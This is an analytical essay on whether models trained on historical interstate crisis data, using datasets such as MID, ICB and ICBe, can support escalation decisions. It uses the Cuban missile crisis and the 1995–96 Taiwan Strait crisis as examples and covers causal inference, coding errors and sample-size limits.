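# Learning escalation judgment from the historical record of interstate crises: what the data can and cannot support

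## What a learned escalation policy would have to know

An interstate crisis is a confrontation in which a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Most crises pass without a major war, but a few do not, and political scientists have been compiling records of both since the 1970s. The International Crisis Behavior Project was founded partly on the assumption that knowledge of past crises can help leaders manage new ones (*Project Info*). More recent proposals are to fit a statistical model to the record and use it for escalation judgment, which means estimating how each available action would change the course of a crisis and choosing accordingly. The result would be a learned policy, which is a rule fitted to data that maps the state of a crisis to a recommended action.

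The Cuban missile crisis illustrates what such a rule would need to know. On the afternoon of October 20, 1962, President Kennedy heard two plans for dealing with Soviet missiles in Cuba. Sixteen were already operational, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted a naval blockade followed by negotiation. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike within days because he thought this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. McNamara replied that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best, would kill several thousand Russians and could end in general war. Taylor thought a blockade would only postpone the use of force and make its consequences worse.

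Kennedy chose the blockade. The Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise to leave Fidel Castro's government alone and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* (1962).

The ideal way to learn whether a blockade was a better choice than a strike in the Cuban missile crisis would be to rerun the crisis several hundred times with the same leaders and the same missiles, choose between the two options at random each time, and record how each run ended. Since the crisis happened only once, the next best data would be a large set of other crises that resembled it in the ways that matter, some with a blockade and some with a strike.

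Even that set would be hard to assemble. It would have to show what leaders knew when they chose, and John McCone, the director of central intelligence, admitted that nobody knew for certain whether nuclear warheads had reached the island. It would have to account for estimates that changed overnight. McCone's memorandum of the next morning, in a CIA collection, records McNamara and Taylor giving a 90 percent probability that a strike would destroy all the missiles. It would also need more than two kinds of action. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, wanted a blockade first and a strike if the building continued. McCone wanted a blockade with a 72-hour deadline. The president liked the blockade partly because it would show within a day or two whether work on the missiles had stopped, which would help him choose the next move.

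### What counts as a crisis, and as escalation

The three conditions that define a crisis come from *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), and all of them concern what a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive. Anyone coding a crisis therefore has to find out what those people believed as well as what they did.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, up to and including war. The definition in *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Army from the research organization RAND, also requires the rise to cross a threshold that at least one party considers significant. Because the parties may disagree about where the thresholds lie, a government can escalate inadvertently by deliberately taking a step that it thinks is tolerable but that the other side thinks crosses a threshold.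 A government may also escalate on purpose, to gain a military advantage or send a message, or by accident, as when aircraft collide. A model trained on a single yes-or-no variable for escalation would treat all these cases as the same, although measures that prevent collisions may do nothing to stop deliberate escalation.

### Four tasks

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which is predicting what would happen if the world were different. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, treat decision as a separate problem with its own mathematics. Together, these give four tasks for crises, in order of rising difficulty. In the table, X is what a government knows about the crisis, Y is 1 if the crisis ends in war and 0 otherwise,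 and Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the government took action a.

| Task | The question in October 1962 | What one has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | How often have past crises ended in war? | The share of recorded cases with Y = 1 |
| Forecasting | How likely is this crisis to end in war? | P(Y = 1 given X) |
| Ranking | Is war likelier after a strike or after a blockade? | P(Y(a) = 1 given X), for each action a |
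| Choosing | Which should Kennedy order? | The action a with the lowest expected loss, given X |

If one crisis in twenty on some list ended in war, that rate describes the list. Using it as a forecast requires assuming that the next crisis will resemble those on the list. Mazarr and colleagues think that knowing what average states typically do gives no firm basis for precise expectations about a particular confrontation.

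Predicting what will happen is not enough to rank the possible actions. Hernán and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may help predict death, but that does not mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

The same mistake is possible with crises. Suppose 50 crises are grave and 50 are mild, and war follows 40 percent of the grave ones and 10 percent of the mild ones, whatever the government does. Governments strike in 40 of the grave crises and 10 of the mild ones, and blockade in the rest. War then follows 17 of the 50 strikes and 8 of the 50 blockades. A model that uses only the action will give a 34 percent chance of war after a strike and 16 percent after a blockade, and its forecasts will be accurate. But an adviser who concluded that blockades are safer would be wrong, because the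 choice between them doesn't affect the chance of war.

The obvious fix is to compare crises of similar gravity, which works if someone knows to adjust for gravity and has measured it. But adjusting for the wrong variable can mislead. Smoking in pregnancy affects birth weight, and Hernán and colleagues point out that an analysis that adjusts for birth weight can make smoking look beneficial for the smallest babies. The analogous mistake here would be to adjust for something the strike had changed, such as the adversary's state of alert afterward. Choosing the right adjustments requires a theory of how crises work, because the data alone cannot show which ones are right.

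Suppose somebody has solved the ranking problem and found, to use invented numbers, that a blockade carries a 2 percent chance of war and a 40 percent chance that the missiles stay, while a strike carries chances of 5 percent and 10 percent. If the only losses that count are war and the missiles staying, the blockade has the lower expected loss exactly when war is more than ten times as bad as living with the missiles. Most people would think nuclear war is much worse than that. But if the risk of war after a strike were 2.1 percent instead of 5 percent, war would have to be more than three hundred times as bad. So the choice depends both on values and on differences in risk far too small for anyone in the Cabinet to have measured.

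Kennedy's advisers also weighed values other than war and missiles. Only one of the four advantages McNamara listed for the blockade concerned the risk of general war. The others were that it would cause the least trouble with allies, that it avoided a surprise attack contrary to American tradition, and that it suited the country's position as a leader of the free world. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought a sudden strike was ruled out because it had no support in law or morality. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, held that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were not negotiable, while Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, would have traded the American missiles in Turkey and the base at Guantanamo for them. No record of past crises could have settled these disagreements. As Sosa and Betancourt note, even calibrated probabilities (war follows 20 percent of the cases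 to which the model gives 20 percent) don't determine what to do until someone specifies how bad each outcome would be.

Analysts have tried the ranking task anyway. In December 2021 VOA carried a report on a US Indo-Pacific Command tool meant to help predict whether an American action would provoke an outsized Chinese reaction. It used data since early 2020 on events affecting relations with China. Mazarr and colleagues built a tool that rates policy options on fifteen factors, such as whether an option threatens a rival's leadership, but they state that it does not generate predictions.

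*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), written for US Strategic Command, examines 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. It concludes that states are best placed to avoid unwanted escalation when their own actions are non-violent and, among other conditions, when they can show strength and the stakes are low. This advice is drawn from what leaders chose to do, so it is only as good as the study's adjustments for confounding circumstances. Those adjustments matter because states may well show restraint mostly in crises that were never very dangerous.

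### When firmness works and when it provokes

International relations theory can't settle in advance whether a firm response lowers the risk of war or raises it, because it offers both answers.

General deterrence means discouraging a challenge before any crisis begins, while immediate deterrence means discouraging an attack once a challenger has made a threat. As Beardsley and colleagues observe, general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis erupts. A record of crises therefore bears mainly on immediate deterrence, and scholars dispute how much it can show even about that.

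According to the deterrence model, firmness prevents attack. War comes when an aggressor doubts that the defender will fight, and concessions made in the hope of better behavior strengthen that doubt. The classic example, given by the political science site Good Authority, is Neville Chamberlain's compromise over the Sudetenland at Munich in 1938, which convinced Hitler that Britain was unwilling to fight for its allies. CIA analysts reasoned the same way in their estimate of October 20, 1962, writing that if the United States accepted the missiles in Cuba, the Soviets would probably see less risk in pressing hard elsewhere, for instance over Berlin.

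In the spiral model, firmness provokes the attack it was meant to prevent. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as a conflict in which each side's hostile behavior provokes more from the other. Fear alone can start one. One state arms or mobilizes for its own safety, its neighbor feels less safe and does the same, and each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. In its estimate, the CIA reasoned similarly that American force against Cuba would put the Soviets under great pressure to respond, and that they might miscalculate and set off a series of actions and reactions that could escalate to general war.

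Van Evera's teaching notes at MIT OpenCourseWare call the deterrence and spiral models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". Both trace war to a government's false expectation that its policy will bring the other side into line. But on the same facts, a government should stand firm under the deterrence model and reassure under the spiral model. The notes add that often one policy works while the other makes things worse, so a compromise between them is not a safe default. Using more force may not even increase the danger. The CIA's analysts thought the Soviets somewhat less likely to retaliate outside Cuba after a fast, effective invasion than after a limited strike, though they admitted they could not say so with much assurance.

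In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two models and asked which of them explains the outbreak of war. He concluded that it depends. The adversary's aims matter a great deal, because an expansionist state takes a concession as a sign of weakness, while a frightened state takes a show of force as the start of an attack. Aims are much harder to code than troop movements, and governments in a crisis have reasons to disguise them.

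Acemoglu (2023) and a co-author build mathematical versions of both models. These versions add two more things that an observer seldom sees: how accurately each side perceives the other's actions, and what each believes about the other's beliefs. A state can also send two messages with a single move. Beardsley and colleagues note that restraint makes a state's promises more credible and may make its threats less so.

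More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose every defender in a class of crises stood firm and a third of the crises ended in war. The deterrence model implies that more than a third would have ended in war had the defenders given way, while the spiral model implies that fewer would have. The record is the same whichever model is right. Sosa and Betancourt prove that when two possible worlds produce the same data but different answers, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however many cases and however much computing power it has.

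### Learning from examples, and why Go was easier

A model learns from a set of past cases, each with inputs (such as the balance of forces and what is at stake) and a known outcome. It starts with arbitrary internal settings, called parameters, and predicts an outcome for each case. An algorithm measures how far the predictions are from the known outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

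Programs that learned board games this way are the best advertisement for the method. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, began with random play and no knowledge except the rules, and within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a board position and produces two things, a set of move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of the final result. After each game against itself, the program adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

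l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. The squared term is the error in the forecast. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities come to match **π**, the probabilities that the program reaches by searching ahead through simulated play. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The forecasting part applies to crises without much trouble, since one can score a forecast of war against what happened, but the rest does not. Searching ahead requires rules that determine what position follows each move, and nobody has such rules for the Soviet leadership. The rules of the game also determine the result z, whereas governments disagree about how to score a crisis that ends in peace with the missiles still in place. Finally, AlphaZero adds random noise to its choices so that it will try moves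 it would otherwise neglect, but no government would order an air strike for the sake of exploration.

Above all, Go can be replayed. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al.) reports that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, reached superhuman strength in a couple of days and five million games. Hernán and colleagues argue that the distinction between prediction and causal inference hardly matters in Go because the program has all the relevant information and can run as many experiments as it needs. In many systems scientists study, the governing laws are only partly known and even one experiment may be impossible.

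It may still be possible to learn from the record. Epidemiologists routinely learn from observational data, though they cannot replay their patients' lives either. They do this by asking narrow questions, such as the average effect of one treatment on mortality, rather than looking for the best possible strategy in every situation. Their estimates rely on causal assumptions that the data cannot verify, so Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can quantify how accurate those estimates are.

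Learning from crises would mean accepting the same trade-off with far fewer cases, about five hundred since 1918, each of which happened only once. Which of the four tasks (describing, forecasting, ranking and choosing) can these cases support?

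## Choosing and checking the crisis data

The figure of about five hundred crises comes from a single dataset. Other lists of interstate confrontations are several times as long or less than half as long, because their makers defined a case differently. Anyone who trains a model on one of these lists adopts its definition of a case and its mistakes.

Four datasets code the Cuban missile crisis differently. The Militarized Interstate Disputes data record it only as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. The International Crisis Behavior data treat it as one crisis involving the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) introduces a third dataset, which codes the case as a threat that Robert Kennedy delivered to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. An older collection by Petersen (1986) instead lists the Soviet Union as the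 threatening state, because it tried to overturn the status quo by building missile sites. A model that learned from Petersen's list whether threats work would count the Soviet withdrawal as a failed Soviet threat.

### What counts as a case

The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) data are the most widely used data on interstate conflict, according to Palmer, McManus and colleagues (2022) in *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014*. A militarized interstate dispute is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The definition in the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* requires that the state direct the act explicitly at the other's government, official forces, property or territory. Coders therefore record observable acts and don't need to know what any leader believed. This simple definition also brings in many minor incidents. Sechser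 mentions airspace violations, exchanges of fire between border guards, and troop exercises in which neither government demanded anything.

The number of cases also depends on whether researchers count disputes or pairs of states. From 1993 to 2001 there were about 300 disputes but more than 500 pairs of states confronting each other within them. The Correlates of War Project has coded incidents systematically only since 1993. To identify pairs in earlier disputes, researchers must either do new research or assume that every state on one side acted against every state on the other.

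The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data start instead from what leaders perceived, using the three conditions that define a crisis. Version 16 contains 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors, the states that met all three conditions. It also contains 1,000 crisis dyads, pairs of states in which at least one was in crisis and at least one had taken hostile action against the other. One government can be in crisis while its adversary is not. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999) found 109 such one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, and states behaved significantly differently in them. A model that takes whole crises as its cases will mix one-sided and two-sided confrontations unless someone adds the distinction, which would first have to be coded for crises after 1994.

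Sechser's dataset is narrower, covering only compellent threats, which demand that another state change something, and not deterrent threats, which try to stop it from acting. Each case must include an explicit demand for a material change, backed by a threat of force. Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950 that American troops should not cross the 38th parallel into North Korea doesn't qualify, since they had not yet crossed. How a threat is classified can depend on whose view of the status quo one accepts. Huth and Russett had classed American threats against China in the 1950s as deterrent because the threats protected Taiwan. Lebow and Stein (1989) objected that to Beijing the same threats looked compellent, an attempt to make China accept its own division. Sechser settles such cases by asking whether the target would have had to change anything on the ground. This makes the coding consistent but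 doesn't show how the target saw the threat.

These lists overlap little. Using generous criteria for a match, Sechser found counterparts to his threats in only 124 of 1,881 militarized disputes and 117 of 435 ICB crises from 1918 to 2001. One reason he gives is that a threat that wins immediate compliance, or that everybody ignores, may never produce the military action or heightened risk of war that would put it on the other lists.

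Three newer datasets refine the older ones. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2024) offers a corrected replacement for MID. Its companion article, *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) dataset, 1816–2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2024), breaks the confrontations into single acts between pairs of states. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset that similarly breaks ICB crises into events, including words and beliefs as well as military acts.

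| Dataset | Period | One record is | A case enters when | Size | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarized Interstate Disputes, version 5 | 1816–2014 | A dispute, or one state's part in it | One state threatens, displays or uses force against another | About 2,500 disputes in version 4.01 | Highest hostility level, up to war; deaths; who prevailed |
| Militarized Interstate Confrontations | 1816–2014 | A confrontation, or one state's part in it | It meets the original MID rules, as Gibler and Miller read them | The MID list after removals, mergers and additions | The same hostility levels; lowest and highest estimates of battle deaths |
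| Militarized Interstate Events | 1816–2014 | One threat, display or use of force between two states | It forms part of a confrontation | At least one event per confrontation | The type of act; deaths for each pair of states |
| International Crisis Behavior, version 16 | 1918–2021 | A crisis, a state in crisis or a pair of states | Leaders perceive a threat, limited time and a higher chance of fighting | 512 crises, 1,131 actors, 1,000 dyads | Level of violence; how the crisis ended |
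| Militarized Compellent Threats | 1918–2001 | A threat against one target | A state explicitly demands a material change and threatens force | 210 threats | Compliance; use of force; whether the target lost 100 or more lives |
| ICBe | 1918–2017 | A thought, statement or action | A sentence in an ICB crisis narrative describes it | 18,783 events in 471 crises | No single outcome; the sequence of moves |

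The ICB data don't directly give the rate at which crises turn into wars, because in some cases the war came first. They distinguish full-scale war from serious clashes, minor clashes and no violence, but a count of crises with full-scale war includes those that began with an attack. Sechser points out that the ICB list includes North Korea's surprise invasion of South Korea in 1950 as well as such unwarlike events as American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947. In the Korean case, the attack set off the crisis, so a model trained to predict full-scale war from the features of a crisis would get credit for "predicting" an invasion that had already happened. Fixing this is tedious, because someone has to date the first fighting in every crisis and discard any information the model could only have had afterward.

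### The audit of the disputes data

Scholars have been reporting errors in the MID data for decades. In preparing version 3.10, released in 2007, the Correlates of War Project investigated queries about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them. It found that most of the other queries came from misreading the coding rules.

Gibler, Miller and Little reviewed the disputes from 1816 to 2001, looked for historical sources for each, and recoded them by the project's published rules. They first published the results in 2016. A later version of their corrections, which Miller describes in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changes more than 72 percent of the original data. It removes 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total. Some had no militarized incident that met the rules, and others were part of another dispute between the same states over the same issue at the same time. They could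 find no source for 19. They made major changes to a further 34 percent of the data, such as to dates, deaths, hostility levels or participants. A little under a quarter of the data had only minor changes.

The individual errors are more alarming than the totals. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a dispute between Germany and Belgium that runs from November 1939 to the German invasion of May 1940. The MID entry for the Second World War covers the same two states over the same months, so every incident between them appears in the data twice. A learning algorithm would treat the two entries as separate confrontations that both ended in war, and so as extra evidence that the features they share predict war.

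Another problem is the variable that records whether the target of a militarized act responded with one of its own. Researchers have used it to study audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat. Gibler and Miller, who dropped the variable, give the example of an ambush in which the victims fight back. If the sources show who started it, the coders record an attack and no response. If the ambush took place somewhere so remote that nobody can establish who started it, they record a clash, and the variable shows that both sides acted. The same fighting can therefore be coded differently depending on what historians know about it.

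The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset mixes two kinds of dispute. Gibler and Little (2017), in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001*, separate military action by one state against another from cases that qualify only because a government protested when a foreign state targeted its private citizens, for example by seizing a fishing boat. They argue that the mixture biases most analyses of conflict.

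In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), Palmer and three colleagues on the Correlates of War team agreed with about 76 percent of the recommended removals and mergers but disputed the claim that the corrections overturn published findings. They found that some of the reversals came from how the auditors had rerun the studies, and that the remaining differences were "rare and modest in scope". The auditors answered in *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement* (Miller, Gibler and Little, 2021) that the team had left more than ten thousand changed values unexamined and had made substantial errors in both of its replications. *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020), the team's rejoinder, defended the replications and argued that the corrections had changed little in the core findings of the two studies.

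The two sides agree that many of the removed cases should go but disagree about how much difference it makes. The team's defense is less reassuring for a learned policy than it may be for historians of war, because the replications tested whether an average relationship keeps its direction and significance. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains why that test can be easy to pass. Random errors in a measurement tend to shrink its estimated effect toward zero without reversing it, so a hypothesis may still hold despite them. Forecasts lack this protection because noisy inputs produce noisy predictions. A government would also be asking about one crisis rather than the average of two thousand.

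Some of the errors also aren't random. The fourth version of MID, which added the years 2002 to 2010, relied on news stories about how disputes began. Gibler and Miller report that its coders recorded victories a quarter as often as in earlier versions and compromises a fifth as often, while stalemates became one and a half times as common. Disputes may have changed a little after 2002, but they are unlikely to have changed that much. A model trained on data from both periods could learn that modern disputes are more likely to end in stalemate, when the difference comes mainly from the coders' sources.

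Researchers can easily check for this error by comparing the share of each outcome in the last years of one release with its share in the first years of the next. A jump at the boundary suggests that the coders changed their methods. If a model improves sharply when given the release each case came from, it has probably learned differences in how the cases were coded.

The corrected data deal with some of this. MID sorts deaths into bands with a boundary at 25, so its coders often had to leave the value blank when a dispute killed somewhere between 20 and 30 soldiers. The confrontation data give a lowest and a highest estimate instead, so no value is missing. However, Gibler and Miller advise caution with even their own version of the outcome variable, which a builder of escalation models would want to use first. They trust this variable least, have not reviewed it as systematically as dates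 and participants, and plan to remove it.

### The moves inside a crisis

A learned policy has to recommend a move, but most of these datasets contain little information about moves. They list the participants, the dates, the highest level of violence and the result. Douglass and colleagues built ICBe to record the moves made between the start of a crisis and its result.

The coding started from the ICB Project's accounts of 471 crises, which a small number of scholars wrote to a common scheme. A coder read the whole account, then identified up to three events in each sentence. For every event, the coder chose a type (a thought, a statement or an action), the parties, whether the means were armed, whether aggression rose or fell, and a more specific label such as a mobilization or an ultimatum. Events can contain other events. For example, a Soviet offer to withdraw missiles from Cuba if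 the Americans withdraw theirs from Turkey is coded as a statement containing two possible actions.

Two experts and two undergraduates usually coded each crisis. A label was kept only if at least one expert had chosen it and a majority of either the experts or the undergraduates had too. Agreement was 31 percent among the undergraduates, 65 percent among the experts and 73 percent after the screening. Coders agreed more on broad questions than on detailed ones.

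Douglass and colleagues noticed that coders disagreed because they could record the same information either as a threat to do something or as a promise not to do it. For example, an American statement that there will be no invasion if the missiles are removed can be read both ways. This matters because the dispute between the deterrence model and the spiral model is largely about whether threats or reassurances work better, and a model trained on the data can't learn the answer from labels that coders apply interchangeably.

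To measure how much the datasets leave out, Douglass and colleagues collected 2,020 documents about the Cuban missile crisis and used language-processing software to find details that recur across them. Fifty-one details appeared in at least five documents, and the ICB account of the crisis contained 17 of them. The ICB account of the 2014 crisis over Crimea and the Donbas contained 23 of 30 such details. ICBe preserved most of what was in the ICB accounts, while the summary codes of ICB and MID captured very little of the context.

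Some of what is missing from the Cuban account happened before the crisis, as defined, began. The United States had been conducting an undeclared campaign against Cuba before Cuba invited Soviet protection. That campaign does much to explain why the missiles were there, but a record that opens with their discovery leaves it out. If a model were given only that record, the Soviet provocation would appear to have no cause.

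I wouldn't lean too hard on the exact fractions.

They come from two unusually famous crises, and the number of writers who mention a detail measures how much people like to retell it, which may differ from how much it influenced the decision. Collecting more events doesn't solve the problem either. ICEWS, which automatically extracts events from the news, holds 17.5 million events, but those for 1995 to 2019 include 263 detonations of nuclear weapons, many times the number of real tests.

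### When did the Taiwan Strait crisis begin?

Much can depend on the starting date a dataset gives a crisis, even though such dates seem uncontroversial. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 is an example.

On January 30, 1995, the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, offered Taiwan closer economic ties and other concessions if it negotiated unification quickly, and refused to rule out force if it delayed. China held military exercises from February to April. On June 7, Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, traveled to the United States for a reunion at Cornell University. Beijing regarded the trip as a challenge to its claim that there is only one China. Between July 1995 and March 1996, China carried out missile tests and live-fire exercises near Taiwan.

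In the ICB data, the crisis begins with Lee's visit. Chen and colleagues think this is too early. Lee's office had told Jiang about the trip in advance through a secret channel, and Jiang's representative had acknowledged the message without warning of any consequences. At first, Beijing's only response was to protest publicly. In mid-June, at a contentious meeting of the group that handled Taiwan policy, the army pressed Jiang to take a harder line. He was poorly placed to refuse, because the army saw him as a civilian with no military experience and he needed support before a party congress due in 1997. Chen and colleagues therefore call the visit the catalyst and the army's pressure later in June the turning point.

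Their account explains why a month passed between the visit and the announcement of the missile tests, but it is a reconstruction. It relies on an interview with a former Taiwanese official for the secret channel and on secondary histories for the meeting. The ICB date is also defensible on ICB's terms, because a government may perceive a threat some weeks before it decides how to respond.

For a model, though, the choice of start date changes which events can be used as evidence. Suppose a model predicts each month's crises from the previous month's events, as one of Chen and colleagues' models does. If the crisis begins on June 7, the model has to predict it from events in May, before Lee had left, whereas if it begins with the first military response in July, the model can use the visit and the protest. A monthly model can't represent the turning point in late June well, because it would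 still label June as the month of onset and would have no information about the argument inside the Chinese leadership.

The two datings also suggest different advice. Someone using a model that ties the crisis to the visit might recommend refusing such visits. On Chen and colleagues' account, the same visit might have led only to a protest if Jiang had been more secure, so an adviser would want to know about his standing with the army. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing a measure of how long a regime has lasted with one of how long its leader has been in office. That would help, but the data would still not show what the army said to Jiang in June.

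### Secrets and closed archives

Governments try to hide much of the information that would be most useful to a model, because a state that reveals how far it is willing to go loses bargaining power. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is worse for recent crises and closed regimes, where researchers can't get into the archives.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how a single secret can distort the coding of a crisis. While the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey stayed hidden, anyone working from public sources would have recorded a Soviet retreat in the face of a blockade, with an American pledge not to invade Cuba as the only concession. That record looks like strong evidence for firmness, but the outcome looks more like a trade once the promise is included.

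Douglass and colleagues observe that the standard account of the Cuban missile crisis includes once-classified details from opened archives, while that of Crimea and the Donbas rests mostly on public reporting. A model trained on well-documented old crises may learn to rely on facts that emerged only decades later. In a live crisis it would have only intelligence reports and newspapers, so it would perform worse than its tests had suggested. A fair test would give the model only the information the government had at the time, but nobody has compiled that information for most of the five hundred crises.

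Even ordinary statistics have gaps. Chen and colleagues give the example of trade, which many researchers use to measure how much two states depend on each other. One standard source omits trade between countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Dropping the pairs with missing figures skews the sample, filling them in adds measurement error, and leaving trade out may deprive the analysis of an important variable. Chen and colleagues say that better methods of filling gaps have made this choice easier, though they work poorly when no other variable in the data correlates well with the missing one.

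### What each dataset teaches a model to predict

A model trained on MID learns to predict whether a militarized act will lead to something worse. Many of the peaceful examples in MID are border incidents that no cabinet ever discussed, so the model can score well by predicting that nothing worse will follow. Training on ICB is closer to what an adviser faces, because its cases had already alarmed somebody. However, the model then learns nothing about the quiet disputes that never got that far. A separate dataset of near crises records some of these.

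A model trained on Sechser's data would learn to predict compliance with demands. Nuclear-armed states that threatened non-nuclear ones got full compliance in 6 of 33 cases, or 18 percent, compared with 46 percent for all other threats. Beardsley and Asal (2009) had found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. Sechser leaves this discrepancy for further research, but the two results concern different outcomes, since a state can do well in a crisis without getting everything it demanded, or without having demanded anything.

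The same difference affects a model's advice about shows of force, such as mobilizing troops. In Sechser's data, threats succeeded half the time when accompanied by a show of force and an eighth of the time otherwise. A model trained to maximize compliance would tend to recommend mobilizing. The MID scale puts a display of force at hostility level 3 and a threat alone at level 2, so a model trained to keep hostility low would count mobilizing itself as escalation and advise against it. Neither pattern establishes how mobilizing affects the risk of war, because governments chose when to mobilize.

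## Measuring how much the data can tell

Even with its errors corrected and its start dates settled, the International Crisis Behavior list has only 512 crises. Simple arithmetic shows how small that sample is for judging escalation, though it would be a respectable size in many fields.

### Nine features use up the record

If each crisis is described by nine yes-or-no features, such as whether the adversary has nuclear weapons, whether the two states share a border and whether they have fought before, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible situations, with about one recorded crisis for each. A tenth feature would double this to 1,024. To compare a blockade with a strike, a model also needs examples of both in each situation.

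The average of one crisis per situation overstates how well the record covers the possible situations. If the 512 crises fell into the 512 situations at random, any given situation would stay empty with probability (511/512)⁵¹², or about 37 percent, so more than a third of new crises would have no precedent. In practice some features tend to occur together, so common situations have several precedents and unusual ones have none. A modeler can measure the problem with the Good-Turing estimate, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes. It estimates the chance that a new crisis will be unprecedented as the share of past crises whose combination of features occurred only once. If 150 of the 512 crises had such a combination, about 29 percent of future crises would be unprecedented, assuming that they come from the same mix as past ones.

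Chen and colleagues make the same point about algorithms that look for patterns with little guidance from theory. They count 487 crises up to 2017, while the possible combinations of variables are practically endless. Forecasting relies on analogous past cases, and when many factors matter there will often be none, especially if the causes of war change over time.

Some methods need far more data than others. To measure the difference, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, copied the records of three groups of patients many times to make large artificial populations, then trained several kinds of model on larger and larger samples. They measured sample size in events per variable, meaning the number of deaths (or other outcomes of interest) divided by the number of features in the model. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds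 up the effects of the features, became stable at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests and neural networks were still unstable above 200. On new patients, the random forests did about as well as logistic regression, but much worse than they had done on the training data.

Suppose 5 percent of the 512 crises ended in war. That would be about 26 wars, enough for one variable at 20 events per variable. Nine variables at 200 events each would require 1,800 wars, or 36,000 crises at the same rate.

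Statisticians dispute rules of this kind. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found that the problem also depends on other factors, such as total sample size. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, propose instead choosing a sample large enough to keep the expected exaggeration in a model's estimates small. But 26 wars for nine variables is fewer than three per variable, well below even the disputed minimum of ten.

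### Telling a 5 percent risk from a 10 percent risk

Comparing two actions across all crises is less demanding, since it requires only two averages. Imagine an experiment that assigns one of two actions to each crisis at random, where one action leads to war 5 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A test at the 5 percent level reports a difference in only 5 percent of experiments where none exists. Power of 80 percent means that the test detects a real difference in four experiments out of five. The number of crises needed for each action is then about

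n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen level and power. Here n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, which is about 430. Two actions would need some 860 crises, far more than the list contains, and no government has assigned its actions at random.

| Risks of war after the two actions | Crises needed per action |
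|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 46 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 |
| 2% and 2.1% | about 315,000 |

The last two rows use the invented risks from the earlier choice between a blockade and a strike, where small differences in risk mattered a great deal. We can detect large differences from the record, but not ones that small. Even if all 512 crises were split evenly between two actions, a risk above 5 percent would have to be at least about 12 percent for a test to reliably distinguish it from 5 percent.

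Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 50 crises per action, a gap has to reach about ten percentage points to count as significant. If the true gap is five points, the result will be significant about one time in six, and the estimate will then be at least double the true gap. A surprisingly large effect from a small set of crises is therefore a reason for suspicion.

Bargaining theory gives some reason to expect small gaps. If leaders can see that an adversary is unusually willing to fight, they should offer it better terms. As Chen and colleagues explain, the adversary's willingness then affects the settlement rather than the chance of war. The remaining cause of war is miscalculation, which observable variables hardly predict. Chen and colleagues compare this to an efficient stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know. The comparison fails when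 leaders don't want an efficient bargain, for example because they would lose power at home if they conceded.

### Twenty crises without a nuclear exchange

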